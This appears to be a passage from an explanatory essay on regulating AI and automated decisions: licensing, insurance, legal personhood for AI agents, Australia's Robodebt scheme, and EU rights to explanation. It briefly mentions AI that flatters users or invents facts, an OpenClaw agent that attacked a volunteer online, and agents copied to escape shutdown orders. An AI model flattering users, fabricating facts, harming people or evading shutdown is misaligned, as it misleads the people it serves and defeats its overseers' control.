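A doctor takes the licensing exams herself and loses her income if a board revokes her licence. With AI, the system is tested but the company earns the income, so lawmakers have to choose which of them to license.

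Two recent proposals differ on whether to approve the company or the AI system. In September 2026, the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Joe Lonsdale, published version 2.1 of a model act that would license a company as a care provider. The American Medical Association's governance framework, published the following month, would authorise an AI system for a defined clinical function, such as renewing prescriptions for blood pressure drugs.

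Both kinds of licence have precedents, which suggest how each would probably work. States license hospitals, and the FDA authorises medical devices for particular uses.

| | Licensing a company, as states license hospitals | Authorising a system, as the FDA authorises devices |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that earns it | The company's staff, procedures, finances and safety record | Test results for the defined function |
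| Who can revoke it | The state agency that granted it | The body that authorised the system |
| Who pays for an injury | The company, if its care was negligent | Whoever is liable under ordinary law |
| Whom a patient can name | The company | The developer, the hospital or a doctor |

If the company were licensed and its software renewed the woman's drug overnight, she could sue the company for negligent care without first working out whether the model, the threshold or the hospital's workload was to blame. If the system were authorised instead, she would still have to work that out, although the association's separate liability proposal would help a court divide the loss.

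Authorising a system gives a regulator better control over what the software does than licensing the company would. A company could earn a licence with one model and replace it six months later with one that nobody outside the company had tested. An authorisation for a defined function could require fresh evidence for each major update. It would also be easier to withdraw in part. A regulator that found a problem with renewals of blood thinners could stop those and leave the rest alone. Closing down a company might leave thousands of patients without their tablets, so regulators may hesitate to do it.

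A state could require both, and Utah's agreements nearly do, since each covers one named company, one product and one set of tasks. Utah is also considering longer-term models. According to the state, one would treat AI somewhat like a new doctor. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor its "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle continuing enforcement.

An exam alone would be a poor basis for licensing AI. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published an argument that AI can pass medical board-style exams and still invent facts, flatter users or give varying answers in practice. A supervised residency would test for some of these faults, but unlike a doctor who has finished residency, the software may change completely in its next update.

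A state could keep the cases from the residency and run each new version of the software through them overnight, which would be impossible with a doctor. This would show whether an update had broken something that used to work, though developers would have to be kept from training on the saved cases.

### What an insurer needs to know

Insurers might supervise AI companies more closely than a small state office can, because insurers lose money when the software fails. To set a price, they need to estimate how often the software will cause a successful claim, how much each claim will cost, and whether many claims will arrive at once.

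Insurers can consult decades of claims against thousands of doctors doing similar work, but a new AI system has no such history. In the earlier cost example, compensation for serious harm came to $3 per renewal, but an insurer that had seen only 1,250 renewals without an injury could not rule out a rate of harm that would cost $720 per renewal. It would have other evidence, such as laboratory tests of the software, but the price would still be partly a guess. The insurer would also have to guess how courts will treat the claims, and the developer may replace the model before anyone finds out.

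Correlated errors make AI harder to insure, because insurance works by spreading losses that happen at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the clinics' mistakes are independent, $21 million will cover the claims in all but about one year in a thousand.

Now suppose that all the clinics use the same software, and the only risk is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update harms a patient at every clinic. The insurer still expects to pay an average of $10 million a year, but in a bad year it needs $1 billion, and investors will want a return for keeping that money available. If they ask for 8% a year on the amount beyond expected claims, the premium is about $89,200 per clinic, roughly eight times the $10,900 each clinic would pay if mistakes were independent.

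Signing up more clinics would not help if they all used that software. The insurer could instead limit how many of its customers depend on one model, but a few companies supply most of the leading models, and two products with different names may run on the same one. It could also cap what it pays for any single event, but that would leave patients without full coverage when one event harmed many of them.

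Since 1957, US federal law has combined private insurance for nuclear power with a limit on the industry's total liability. Reactor operators now also have to contribute to a shared pool if an accident at any US reactor costs more than private insurance covers. A similar pool could work for AI developers. It would give them a reason to monitor one another's safety, but careful companies would have to help pay for accidents caused by careless ones.

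An insurer that can get the right data could predict claims against AI software better than claims against a single doctor, because a doctor has too few claims for her record to predict much, while software that makes millions of decisions quickly builds up a useful record. The insurer could charge less to a developer that keeps its logs, reports updates and audits a random sample of decisions. It could also require specific precautions, such as the $200,000 check on blood results in the earlier example. That check would have prevented 30 injuries worth $9 million, so an insurer that expected to pay for even a few of them would insist on it.

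### What current policies cover

Most existing insurance was written before AI made clinical decisions, and the woman's chance of payment would depend on which policy applied.

- A doctor's malpractice policy normally covers her negligence whether or not she used software, unless the insurer has added an exclusion. It would probably not pay for an overnight renewal, because the doctor is unlikely to be liable for one.
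- General liability policies cover businesses against many claims for injury, though they often leave out professional services. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes.
- Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 a company called Armilla began offering a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

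The design of performance policies matters for patients. Armilla's policy reportedly paid only if the tool's performance had fallen below its initial level. Such a policy would help if an update made the renewal software worse, but it might pay nothing if the software had always overlooked kidney results, because its performance would not have changed.

Utah's requirement for malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI suits injured patients better, because it starts from the harm done to them. A state that copied it should probably also set a minimum amount of coverage and ask to see the policy's exclusions.

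### Giving an AI agent assets of its own

Licensing and insurance work only if there is a company that somebody can find. A few scholars have proposed giving AI agents limited legal standing, so that an injured person could make a claim against the agent itself.

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons although they feel no shame or pain, so an AI agent wouldn't need to be conscious or fit for blame to become one. In a limited version of legal personhood for AI, somebody would register the agent before it acted, the agent would hold money or insurance that a court could seize, and a court could order its shutdown.

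Maritime law offers a precedent for suing an AI system. A person with a claim from a collision can often sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies. The same approach could have helped the volunteer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked online.

In 2024, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed letting future AI systems that pursue their own goals make contracts, hold property and bring claims for injury. A system that could gain from trade would have a reason to cooperate with people and something to lose if it did not, as with Becker and Stigler's bond. But letting today's renewal software hold money would not make it more careful, because it has no use for money.

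The main objection is that legal standing would protect owners from liability. Suppose a developer registers its renewal agent with $50,000 to cover claims, and the agent causes a $300,000 injury. If only the agent is liable, the patient bears the remaining $250,000 and the developer can register a new agent the next day. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised this objection in 2017, citing the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that collapsed in 1985 with large debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts.

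Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the owner liable for any damages the agent's assets don't cover. The patient would take the $50,000 from the agent and claim the rest from the developer. Legal standing would then add little when the developer is known and solvent. Cars have number plates and compulsory insurance without being legal persons, and a law could similarly require owners to register and insure their AI agents.

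The proposal is most appealing, but also hardest to apply, when an agent's owner can't be found. An operator who wants to stay hidden will not register an agent or give it money. Registration would work only if banks, cloud computing companies and large websites refused to deal with unregistered agents. Shutting down an agent is also difficult because it can be copied. A court would have to decide whether an order against one copy covered the others, and an operator could restart the same model under a new name.

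Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. But more than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and by 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI did not need legal personality.

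These state laws prevent owners from using an AI "person" as a shield, but they still allow registration, compulsory insurance and shutdown orders. Utah has such a law and lets software renew prescriptions, with a company and a named doctor remaining the legal persons involved. The bans may be less complete than they look. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, put software in control of it and then withdraw, letting the software in effect own property and make contracts through the company. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this.

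### Sorting systems by risk and ownership

Few AI systems need all of these measures. Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, has proposed sorting systems by how risky they are and whether an owner can be held responsible. The examples above might be sorted as follows.

| | An owner can be held responsible | No owner can be held responsible |
|---|---|---|
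| Low risk | A clinic's appointment reminders: ordinary liability is enough | An anonymous agent that suggests code changes: websites could require registration |
| High risk | Renewal software: a licence, insurance and monitoring | An anonymous agent that prescribes drugs: pharmacies should refuse its prescriptions |

An AI agent that nobody answers for can be dangerous even if a hospital could safely run the same model, so it is useful to ask about ownership as well as risk. Licensing an anonymous AI prescriber would achieve nothing, because nobody could apply for the licence or lose it.

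The sorting would need regular updating because a system can move from one column to the other even if its software doesn't change. A licensed start-up with an identifiable owner and a good safety record may go bankrupt within days, while clinics continue to run its software. A regulator could require such a company to keep its insurance in force for several years after it closes, as many retiring doctors do, and to name another organisation to take over the monitoring.

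## Government decisions and the right to a human decision

People who depend on the state can rarely go elsewhere, while patients can change doctors and a clinic can stop using a start-up's software. For example, if the woman who collapsed can no longer work and the ministry's software rejects her claim for a disability benefit, she can't take the claim to another ministry.

The state also has powers that most companies lack. A shop usually has to persuade a court before it can take money it thinks a customer owes, but a benefits agency can often deduct a supposed debt from the next payment. In return, officials need a legal basis for their actions and must often give reasons that a person can challenge before a tribunal or court. Judges are held accountable in a similar way, largely through reasons and appeals instead of lawsuits against them. If nobody at the ministry can explain why the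 software rejected the woman's claim, she has little to challenge on appeal.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money. The scheme became known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the inquiry's account of how the scheme worked.

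Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, while employers reported recipients' pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. The department compared the two reports. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, the department's system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given and recalculated the benefit.

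Suppose a shop worker has a job for half the year, then loses it and claims benefit for the other half. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she can earn A$300 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar she earns above that.

| Earnings per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the system assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

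She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But the system treats her as having earned A$700 above the limit in every fortnight on benefit, so it calculates an overpayment of A$350 for each one. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of A$4,550, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to A$5,005.

Averaging gives the right answer if someone earned the same amount every fortnight, but people often claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or become irregular. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, told ANU Reporter that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that" when he warned about the problem in 2017.

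### Proving what you earned five years ago

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply details. Under Robodebt, the department treated its own estimate as correct unless the recipient disproved it. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

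Recipients had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Many people never responded. The department often had only an old address for them, and in its own 2015 trials only about 40% of people made contact. Some first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Those who received a debt notice could not check it, because it did not explain the calculation. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

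### Warnings that changed nothing

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

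By January 2017 the press had published many stories about false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister explaining what was wrong. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme then.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme. Social Services first sent him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, but did not send him the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied it but falsely told him that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report against their critics.

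Some members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that average earnings alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those people's cases and kept averaging everyone else's earnings. It did not appeal the rulings, although an appeal might have produced one that was harder to ignore. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them.

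In August 2018 a law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but the government never had the draft finalised or acted on it. When a recipient challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case. The government stopped relying on averages that November, only after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had confirmed in September that they could not establish a debt on their own.

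### Who paid and who was punished

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion of debts. It also settled a class action, which paid recipients about A$112 million in 2022. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the recipients' lawyers appealed against that settlement and won a better one. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026 for about 125,000 registered claimants. That is an average of A$3,800 each.

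Two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices told the court their views on the settlement. The judge criticised officials for being "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. Taxpayers are funding the settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants who want an individual assessment can expect payments to begin in mid-2028, nearly 12 years after the mass letters started.

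Officials have faced much lighter consequences over Robodebt. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* attributes 12 of the breaches to Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. Penalties such as demotions and fines apply only to people who still work for the public service. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against people who had left.

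The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the scheme's development and later became prime minister. The Point (2026) reports that Withnell and Wilson had both retired.

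The anti-corruption investigators did not refer either official for prosecution. Both had made important admissions to the investigators, but prosecutors can't use such admissions in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak. American pilots who report their own mistakes get similar protection, but they report before anyone is hurt, while the officials made their admissions years after the scheme had ended. The admissions gave the public a better explanation of what had happened but made punishment less likely.

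### A rule anyone could have checked

Robodebt divided a person's income for a period by the number of fortnights in it, then applied the ordinary benefit rules to the result. Officials could predict what this averaging would do, and their own lawyers had told them it might be unlawful. Matthias's worry that nobody can predict how a learning system will behave does not apply here, because Robodebt was not a learning system.

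Accountability failed because officials concealed that advice and the institutions meant to check them did not stop the scheme. The Ombudsman accepted a false explanation, and the tribunal could correct only the cases that reached it. So even a system that everyone can understand may go unchallenged for years. A learning system would probably make matters worse, because lawyers could not find the flaw just by reading the rule.

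Having a person handle each case would not have been enough either. In 2015, before the online system was ready, the department ran a manual version of the new process, in which staff still relied on the employer's figure if a recipient did not respond. Officers under the older process could avoid false debts because they gathered evidence from employers, which the new process no longer required.

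The Royal Commission's recommendations on automation mostly concern outside scrutiny. The Commission recommended that people affected by an automated decision have a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of the process, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules. It also proposed a body that could audit automated decisions. Such a body would need to obtain documents for itself to be useful, since the Ombudsman's main mistake was to trust what officials gave him.

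### When a score counts as a decision

European law gives people some protection against automated decisions before anything goes wrong. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

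A ministry would usually rely on the exception for legislation. Under such a rule, the Australian government would have needed to ask parliament to authorise Robodebt, which might have exposed the problem. But officials who ignored the benefits law might have ignored this rule too.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person issue the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement for the first time. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but called the details a trade secret. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

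The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave her without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and the lender could say it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court therefore considered how lenders use the score in practice as well as who formally makes the decision.

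The same reasoning could apply to a ministry that buys scores for benefit claims from a developer. If officials almost always reject claims with low scores, the developer may be making automated decisions even though an official approves each decision. The Court did not say exactly how heavily officials must rely on a score for it to count as an automated decision. The scores would be harder to classify if officials departed from them in one case in five than if they never did.

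### What explanation people are owed

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people can learn about an automated decision. The Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit as too poor. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator.

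The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to the judgment as quoted by Datenschutz-Notizen. A complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell her how different data about her would have changed the result. For a learning system, such an explanation is far more practical than describing millions of numbers.

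A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must inform the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet therefore could not refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret.

An explanation of this kind would have helped many Robodebt recipients. The shop worker would have seen the mistake at once if her notice had stated that the department assumed she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. But she would not have learned from the explanation that averaging was unlawful, and it would not have helped people who never received the notice.

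Britain has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally let software make significant decisions as long as it informs people and lets them respond, have a person intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits on the use of sensitive data, such as health records, could still protect the woman claiming disability benefit. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

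Other laws give people a right to an explanation even if a person made the final decision. France has required public bodies since 2016 to explain on request how an algorithm contributed to a decision about someone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Under laws like these, a ministry cannot avoid having to explain a decision by adding an official who merely approves the software's output.

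### Bearing the weight of a decision

Explanations and appeals help people whom the software has treated wrongly. Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that people can lose something important even if the software has treated them correctly.

Susienka starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply because they are people. She thinks that when a judge sentences someone to life in prison, this respect requires the judge to appreciate what the sentence will mean for that person's life and to endorse it anyway. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, an AI system can't do this because it lacks self-consciousness and the vulnerability that lets people feel compassion. A defendant sentenced by software would therefore be denied this respect, even if every human judge would have passed the same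 sentence. Unlike the responsibility gap, this loss doesn't depend on anything having gone wrong.

She also worries about the people who hand over their decisions. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence may come to doubt the law that requires it, but such doubts don't arise when software applies the law. As citizens make fewer of these decisions, she argues, they may lose the ability to make them and the sense that their society's rules are up to them.

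John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), that people care about how others reach a decision as well as the result. On this view, a patient might reasonably want the most accurate diagnosis regardless of what produces it, while a defendant might also value being judged by a fellow citizen who can take responsibility for the sentence.

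One of Susienka's objections, that AI judges people by statistics about others like them, is weak. She writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". But doctors also reason from statistics when they order a scan because similar patients often had clots, and they would be worse doctors if they didn't. Software can also use more details about a person than a busy official has time to read.

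A more serious difficulty is that human decision-makers often don't bear the moral weight either. The Indiana judge who approved a girl's sterilisation without a hearing showed her little recognition, and the officials behind Robodebt were also human. Susienka can reply that these people failed in a duty they could have fulfilled, whereas software never could. This is true, but it supports a right to an attentive decision, which is much harder to guarantee than a human one. An official deciding hundreds of claims a week may have no more time to think about the woman's life than the doctor with 90 seconds per renewal had to think about her potassium.

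Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, for example if the alternative is a long delay. She would also let people choose an AI judge, which some might want because human judges have treated people like them unfairly. She leaves it to public debate to settle which decisions must stay with people.

### Accuracy, speed and a working appeal

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that there is any general right to a human decision. In his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*, he examines several possible justifications, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and the need for the state to treat each person as an individual, and finds that none of them justifies a general right. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which roughly means that people could go to court to insist on software that is accurate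 and doesn't discriminate. Susienka cites Huq as an advocate of the right to a human decision, although the article concludes nearly the opposite.

Huq's proposal suits decisions with a right answer that someone can eventually check, such as whether a claimant earned more than the limit. It is harder to apply to a criminal sentence, because no later event shows whether five years was the right length. The comparisons with judges in New York and Wisconsin showed that, even for predictions, whether software is more accurate depends on the system.

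A person waiting for money may also care more about speed than about who decides. If software could approve the woman's disability claim tonight and an official would need four months, she would probably choose the software. If the software rejected her claim, she would have much more reason to want a person to decide. A ministry could let software approve claims but require an official to make every refusal, though it would have to check that the software was not approving claims that should be refused.

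The usual compromise is to let software decide first and give people a right to appeal to a human. Whether this works depends on how many people appeal. Suppose a ministry receives 100,000 valid claims, that officials would reject 5,000 of them and software 3,000, and that 90% of appeals against these rejections succeed.

| Who decides first | Wrongly rejected | Share who appeal | Still rejected after appeals |
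|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 5,000 | 60% | 2,300 |
| Software, with clear reasons | 3,000 | 60% | 1,380 |
| Software, without clear reasons | 3,000 | 10% | 2,730 |

The software makes 40% fewer mistakes than the officials, but if people can't understand its decisions well enough to appeal, it leaves more of them without their benefit than the officials do. A ministry that reports only its software's accuracy would miss this.

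Appeals also have to help people who did not appeal. The tribunal members who heard Robodebt cases questioned the rule as well as applying it, as Susienka hopes human decision-makers will, but their rulings helped only the people who had appealed. The Royal Commission recommended publishing important decisions at this level and bringing them to senior officials' attention. A ministry could go further and suspend similar automated decisions whenever a tribunal finds a flaw in the rule behind them.

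### What people want

Research is mixed on whether people want humans to make decisions. Susienka cites a 2021 poll by IE University in Spain in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some members of parliament with AI. This may reflect distrust of politicians more than trust in AI, and choosing a legislature is quite different from having software decide your own benefit claim.

For *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to judge the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants thought the human judge was fairer. The gap narrowed if the AI's decision was easier to interpret and if the parties had a hearing. People may therefore value a human judge largely for the chance to speak and to understand the result. Theo Araujo and colleagues found less resistance to AI in a 2020 study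 of 958 Dutch adults, who often rated automated decisions in areas such as health and justice at least as highly as those of human experts.

Almost all of these participants were imagining a decision about somebody else or a fictional case. People who have lost a benefit might feel differently, and those who have waited months for an official might feel differently again. A ministry could learn more by letting claimants choose between software and an official and recording what they chose, how long they waited and whether they thought the result was fair. It would have to make the two waits similar for some claimants, because otherwise their choices might reflect only how urgently they needed the money.
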